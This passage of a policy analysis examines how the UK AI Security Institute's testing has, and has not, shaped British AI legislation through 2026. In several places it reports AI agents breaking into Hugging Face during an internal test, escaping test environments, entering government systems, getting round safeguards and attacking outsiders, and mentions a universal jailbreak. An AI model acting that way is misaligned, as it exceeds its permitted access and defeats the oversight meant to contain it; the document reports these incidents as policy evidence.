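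By December MPs knew there would be no AI bill in that session of Parliament. In a debate that month, one MP called this "profoundly disappointing" and said that regulating a technology years after it has spread is merely "damage control" (Parallel Parliament, *AI Safety Debate*, 2025). The MP's example was deepfake pornography, which Parliament had left out of the Online Safety Act of 2023. In June 2026 members of the House of Lords were still proposing an AI bill, and one wanted a committee of both Houses to take evidence first (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

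In 2026 the government also planned to make testing compulsory before a model's release. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July, abolished the science and technology department and divided up its work. The plan had already lapsed by then, the Guardian reported on 18 September, but the reorganisation may have made it harder to revive. In September ministers admitted that parts of the old department still had nowhere to go, according to Koopman (2026), *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*.

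By then OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, asked Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, what the incident meant for British policy. In her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked what companies had to report about such events, whether the government was considering "additional statutory requirements", and how confident ministers were in the developers' own tests before release.

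Later that month, Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, the chairman of the Commons business committee, that ministers were "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". The letter does not name a law or a finding that would lead to one. Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that two weeks later the government still could not agree on how far its rules should go or which risks they should address.

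### Testing by consent

MPs had worried about AISI's dependence on the companies since its first months. In a May 2024 report, the science committee praised AISI's "impressive and growing" team but expressed "major concern" that the institute could not access developers' future models, Research Professional News reported. The committee was reacting to press reports that some companies had not given AISI their models to test before release, although they had agreed to do so at Bletchley Park.

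Access then improved. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations that had access to both Mythos and Fable before their release, and that it had used this access to identify risks, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

AISI's access to new models worsened again in September. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported on 9 September that Anthropic had not submitted its latest model. On 25 September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had refused for the second time within a month, and that AISI would not get OpenAI's new models either. At the time, the White House had asked developers to hold back new models until US agencies had reviewed them. The Trump administration later withdrew the request,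 according to a newspaper report relayed by *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). The companies had no legal duty to follow Washington's request or to let AISI test their models, and they complied with the government that had more power over them.

Members of Parliament also depend on consent, from ministers and AISI as well as from companies. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI their newest models before release, as Google DeepMind had done with Gemini 3. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Narayan answered that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested". This refusal may protect AISI's relations with the companies. But in February 2024 one of the conditions for a law had been doubt that all the companies would keep their promises. Without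 such answers, MPs cannot tell which companies do.

In a letter to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, Byrne's Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that AISI had gone almost two months without confirming a meeting the committee had requested.

In November Byrne asked Anthropic for the full version of METR's report on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had removed confidential information from the public version. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's British and Irish business, refused on 4 December in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White said the missing material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at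 Anthropic*. He argued that commercial secrecy was a reason not to publish the material but did not prevent Anthropic from showing it to a parliamentary committee in confidence. He asked for a copy by 11 December.

### *Guardrails for growth*

Byrne's committee had begun public hearings on AI safety on 13 October with former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, who said they had left over safety concerns. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind then responded. AISI and senior officials appeared on the last panel, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

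The committee published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November. It praised AISI's "invaluable work" but found that Britain had no legal framework for the safety of frontier AI. Because AISI is not a regulator and relies on voluntary cooperation, companies do not have to disclose incidents to it, or act if AISI thinks a model is dangerous and they disagree.

The committee identified ten gaps in British arrangements. The table lists each gap with an earlier event or finding that may be a reason to close it, though the committee did not necessarily rely on these.

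| Gap | Earlier event or finding |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harms and risks | In 2024 AISI had yet to define which test results were dangerous |
| No legal power to obtain models | AISI lost access to new American models for 17 days |
| No independent verification of safety claims | Anthropic removed evidence from METR's public report |
| Too few controls on training, internal use and containment | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test |
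| No required safety evidence before release | AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested |
| No compulsory reporting of incidents | OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare break-in three months late |
| No power to restrict or stop a model | The US government had to use export controls to stop Fable 5 |
| Weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | AISI found open-weight models only 4 to 7 months behind at hacking |
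| Inadequate liability and redress | A model attacked outsiders during an AISI test |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | Former employees described their concerns to the committee |

Only the rows on jailbreaks and open-weight models rest on AISI's measurements. Most of the others concern accidents, or difficulties AISI had in doing its work. The government's experience of running a testing institute for three years and losing access to the models is good evidence for a legal power to obtain them. But that experience taught it about companies and other governments rather than about the technology, which Sunak had wanted time to understand.

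The committee also stresses events in its summary. It blames the loss of public trust on agents that had broken out of test environments, entered government systems and got round safeguards. It cites its own witnesses for the claim that frontier AI is advancing faster than anyone's ability to manage the risks. It also cites Ken McCallum, the head of the security service MI5, on hostile actors' interest in using AI for attacks and biological weapons. AISI officials were among the witnesses in October, so AISI's test results may have influenced the committee through them. That kind of influence is hard to detect with the four checks.

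The committee proposed five kinds of action:

- specific laws and regulations against known risks
- a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm
- a framework of digital rights, with remedies for people whose rights a system violates
- criminal penalties for using models to do harm
- an international convention on AI safety

The duty to prevent harm is the most ambitious domestic proposal. A general duty does not need a computing threshold or a test score, so it would not go out of date as models improve. But someone would have to decide after each incident whether the developer had done enough, and test results would be natural evidence. The duty could therefore give AISI's work legal consequences without making AISI a regulator. The Tony Blair Institute had argued that AISI should stay out of regulation. One practical reason to agree is that a company may show more of its weaknesses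 to a tester that cannot fine it.

### The government's objection

On 6 December Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a law on independent testing in a BBC interview. He said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks disappear (Corbett, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, 2026). Companies in the United States and China develop most frontier models, and Reynolds warned that Britain might lose access to their technology if it legislated alone (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026).

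The committee had already accepted part of this reasoning. It noted that the developers of most leading models, open and closed, are headquartered beyond Britain's legal reach. If Britain required a long test before release, a company could sell its model elsewhere first, and British hospitals and software firms would have to wait. If the model could find security flaws, attackers abroad would also get it before British defenders did.

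Reynolds's objection is weaker against other parts of the committee's programme. A law that protects whistleblowers in London or makes a company report an accident within a few days does not delay a release. A large developer would probably not leave the British market over such a duty when California and the EU already impose similar ones. Not all the companies oppose legislation, either. White's letter to Byrne mentions that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had just published five principles for AI safety laws, including a limit on how fast AI may improve itself.

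In 2023 ministers put off a law because they did not yet understand the technology. Three years later Reynolds gave a different reason, that most of the companies were foreign. This had also been true in 2023, and testing could not change it.

### Narrower laws

Britain has no frontier AI law, but it has been writing binding rules on particular dangers. If AISI's results influenced legislation, that influence would most likely appear in those rules.

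The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill comes closest to AISI's subject. It tightens security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extends them to data centres and to companies that manage other organisations' computer systems. Organisations covered by the bill must report serious attacks within 24 hours. The government had decided to regulate those management companies in November 2022, a year before AISI existed, so AISI's tests cannot have prompted that part of the bill. Ministers introduced the bill in November 2025, five months before AISI tested Mythos.

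After those tests, a member of Parliament asked whether the government would change the bill to deal with the new dangers. The minister praised AISI for working with Anthropic on Mythos before its deployment, according to Westminster Brief. The minister announced no change to the bill, saying only that it already covered data centres because of the cyber risks to them and that the government would keep the matter under review.

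One written submission to Parliament on the bill did cite AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and objected that AISI would receive none of the incident reports the bill requires. If an AI system in a power station failed in an unexpected way, for instance, the country's main experts on such systems might never see the data.

In late November hackers forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) offline. Burnham said the speed and nature of the attack suggested the use of AI tools. On 30 November, following the attack, the government promised an amendment committing it to review whether the bill's rules should cover government services, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

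In November 2025 the government proposed letting approved developers and child protection organisations test whether AI models can produce child abuse images. Creating such images is illegal, so testers had risked committing a crime. Ministers supported the change with evidence of what people were already doing with AI. They cited figures from the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes this material, whose reports of AI-generated abuse images had more than doubled in a year.

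In February 2026, ministers promised to bring all AI chatbots under the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content. The proposal came weeks after Grok had produced sexual images of real people, and that scandal explains it better than any evaluation does.

AISI has found that a frontier model makes novices much more likely to write a workable plan for recovering a virus. This is a good reason to make companies check who orders synthetic DNA. Britain's screening guidance of October 2024 doesn't require them to, and it came out more than a year before AISI published the finding. None of these measures has a documented link to an AISI test.

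### Repairs and advice

AISI's influence is much easier to see among the companies it tests. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that AISI had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, and that it responded with software fixes, among other changes. Anthropic wrote the same month that a universal jailbreak found by government testers had led it to redesign its safeguards instead of patching that one flaw. These cases pass the checks for timing and content. In each, testers described a weakness and the developer then removed it. This is direct use, although it changed products rather than law.

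Most of the evidence that AISI's testing improved safeguards comes from companies, which have an interest in appearing responsible. AISI's own measurements also suggest improvement, since its experts needed far longer to break the safeguards of a later system than those of an earlier one. But these were different systems, so the comparison cannot show how much of the improvement was due to AISI.

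Repairs of this kind help only where the developer cooperates, because AISI cannot insist on them. A company can decline a repair it considers too expensive. In April 2026 Narayan told Parliament that AISI works with companies to "suggest mitigations", according to Parallel Parliament. Such repairs also do nothing for an open-weight model whose users can remove the safeguards.

Officials have also used the results, as the NCSC did in its advice after the Zero Energy tests. In a March 2026 answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament, the government said that AISI shares information on AI capabilities with foreign partners "to inform decision making" and works particularly closely with Britain's security partners. Some of this advice may have prevented attacks, but outsiders cannot confirm or rule this out because such advice leaves few public records.

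### The letter to Burnham

On 29 November 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) sent Burnham a four-page letter, which he asked it to publish the next day. AISI warned that companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models, and that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". It saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Its main conclusion, which Burnham read to a parliamentary committee, was that AI's abilities could outrun people's ability to control them, though it remained "highly uncertain" (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

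Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. He also said he would seek an agreement among the G20, the group of large economies that Britain leads in 2027. Under this "Manchester Compact", developers would be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts would check how they manage those risks. AISI was to publish proposed international standards before the G20's next meeting.

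This is the clearest conceptual use of AISI's work in Britain. The prime minister cited the institute, adopted its description of the problem and changed the government's priorities. But AISI was not his only source. He had spoken to Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind the day before the letter's date, and the attack on the DWP was only days old. The letter also gave a judgement about where the whole industry was heading, which rests on much more than any one test.

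The Budget had put another £500 million into frontier AI testing, cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils before the letter. The letter therefore can't have been the reason for the money, though it may have strengthened the case for spending it.

Burnham did not announce a domestic law on frontier models, and Reynolds argued against one six days later. Their positions are consistent if the government believes that only an international agreement can bind foreign developers without Britain losing access to their models. But a G20 agreement would need the consent of the United States and China. The leaders' summit that Burnham hopes will adopt it is a year away, in November 2027, and he told MPs that the world could not wait that long to act.

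### Did testing replace a law?

Critics can point out that ministers often answered questions about legislation by talking about testing. Soon after the King's Speech of November 2023, an MP asked Michelle Donelan, then the science secretary, whether to expect an AI bill. She said no, then talked about Britain's spending on AI safety and the "landmark agreement around pre-deployment testing", according to a transcript published by the UK Parliament.

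Labour ministers gave similar answers. In July 2025 an MP asked whether the government would give the AI Security Institute (AISI) statutory powers, and Clark replied that regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use, as when a bank or a hospital adopts one. In October a member of the Lords asked about binding regulatory functions for AISI, and Baroness Lloyd replied that it was committed to "rigorous, scientific research" into the most serious risks. The same day, Narayan was asked how compulsory testing would affect risks to the public. According to Parallel Parliament, he replied that AISI tested models in "voluntary collaboration" with developers and had tested more than 30.

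Carol Weiss would have called these answers tactical. They show that ministers found AISI useful when they had no bill to offer, but not that AISI stopped a bill. Between the 2024 election and the summer of 2025, Labour planned both a law and a stronger institute. Relations with Washington and the dispute over copyright reportedly delayed the law. Both would have existed without AISI, so Britain would probably have had no frontier AI law in 2026 even if Sunak had never founded the institute.

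AISI may also have discouraged legislation because its work depends on the goodwill of a few companies, and ministers are proud of its access to their models. This gives the government a reason not to annoy the companies with a law they dislike. Reynolds's warning about losing access to technology suggests that ministers think this way, though he was not speaking about AISI's tests in particular.

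Informing regulation was one of AISI's original purposes, and it is the one that has produced the least so far. In the institute's founding documents, the UK government wrote that governments could develop effective "policy and regulatory responses" only if they understood the technology better. The documents also promised that AISI would not be a regulator, which partly supports defenders who could argue that its real purpose was repairs, advice and briefings.

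The defence has more force as an argument about harm. In the worked example of a government deciding whether to regulate now or wait for a test, waiting cost more than acting at once unless a bad result was likely to lead to a law. Suppose that developers also repair what the testers find, and that this removes a third of the harm, both during the wait and afterwards. The harm during the wait falls from 30 to 20 and the later harm from 70 to about 47. With *u* again as the probability that a dangerous result leads to a law, the expected cost of waiting becomes

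0.3 × [20 + 20*u* + 46.7(1 − *u*)] = 20 − 8*u*.

Regulating at once costs 20, so waiting is now no worse even if no law ever follows. Voluntary repairs can therefore justify a long wait. If they remove only a tenth of the harm, the expected cost of waiting is 27 − 12.9*u*, and waiting is better only if a law follows more than half the time. Nobody has measured how much of the harm voluntary repairs remove, but the share is probably higher for amateurs' misuse of closed models than for misuse of open-weight models.

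The defence fails entirely for some harms because AISI does not test for them. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) describes software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect ethnic minorities, and software that flags workers for discipline without good reason. The committee found the law on such systems "patchy and confused" and complained that large developers can pass legal responsibility on to the smaller organisations that use their products. Baroness Lloyd listed the risks that AISI studies as cyber and chemical-biological risks, criminal misuse and autonomous systems. If the government delays rules on prisons and workplaces until it understands AI better, AISI's work is unlikely to provide that understanding.

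More testing may not bring the agreement that would make a law easy to write, even on the subjects AISI studies. In October 2026, three years after Sunak's speech, the House of Commons Library briefing for MPs *AI safety* (Rough, 2026) noted continuing disagreements about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them.
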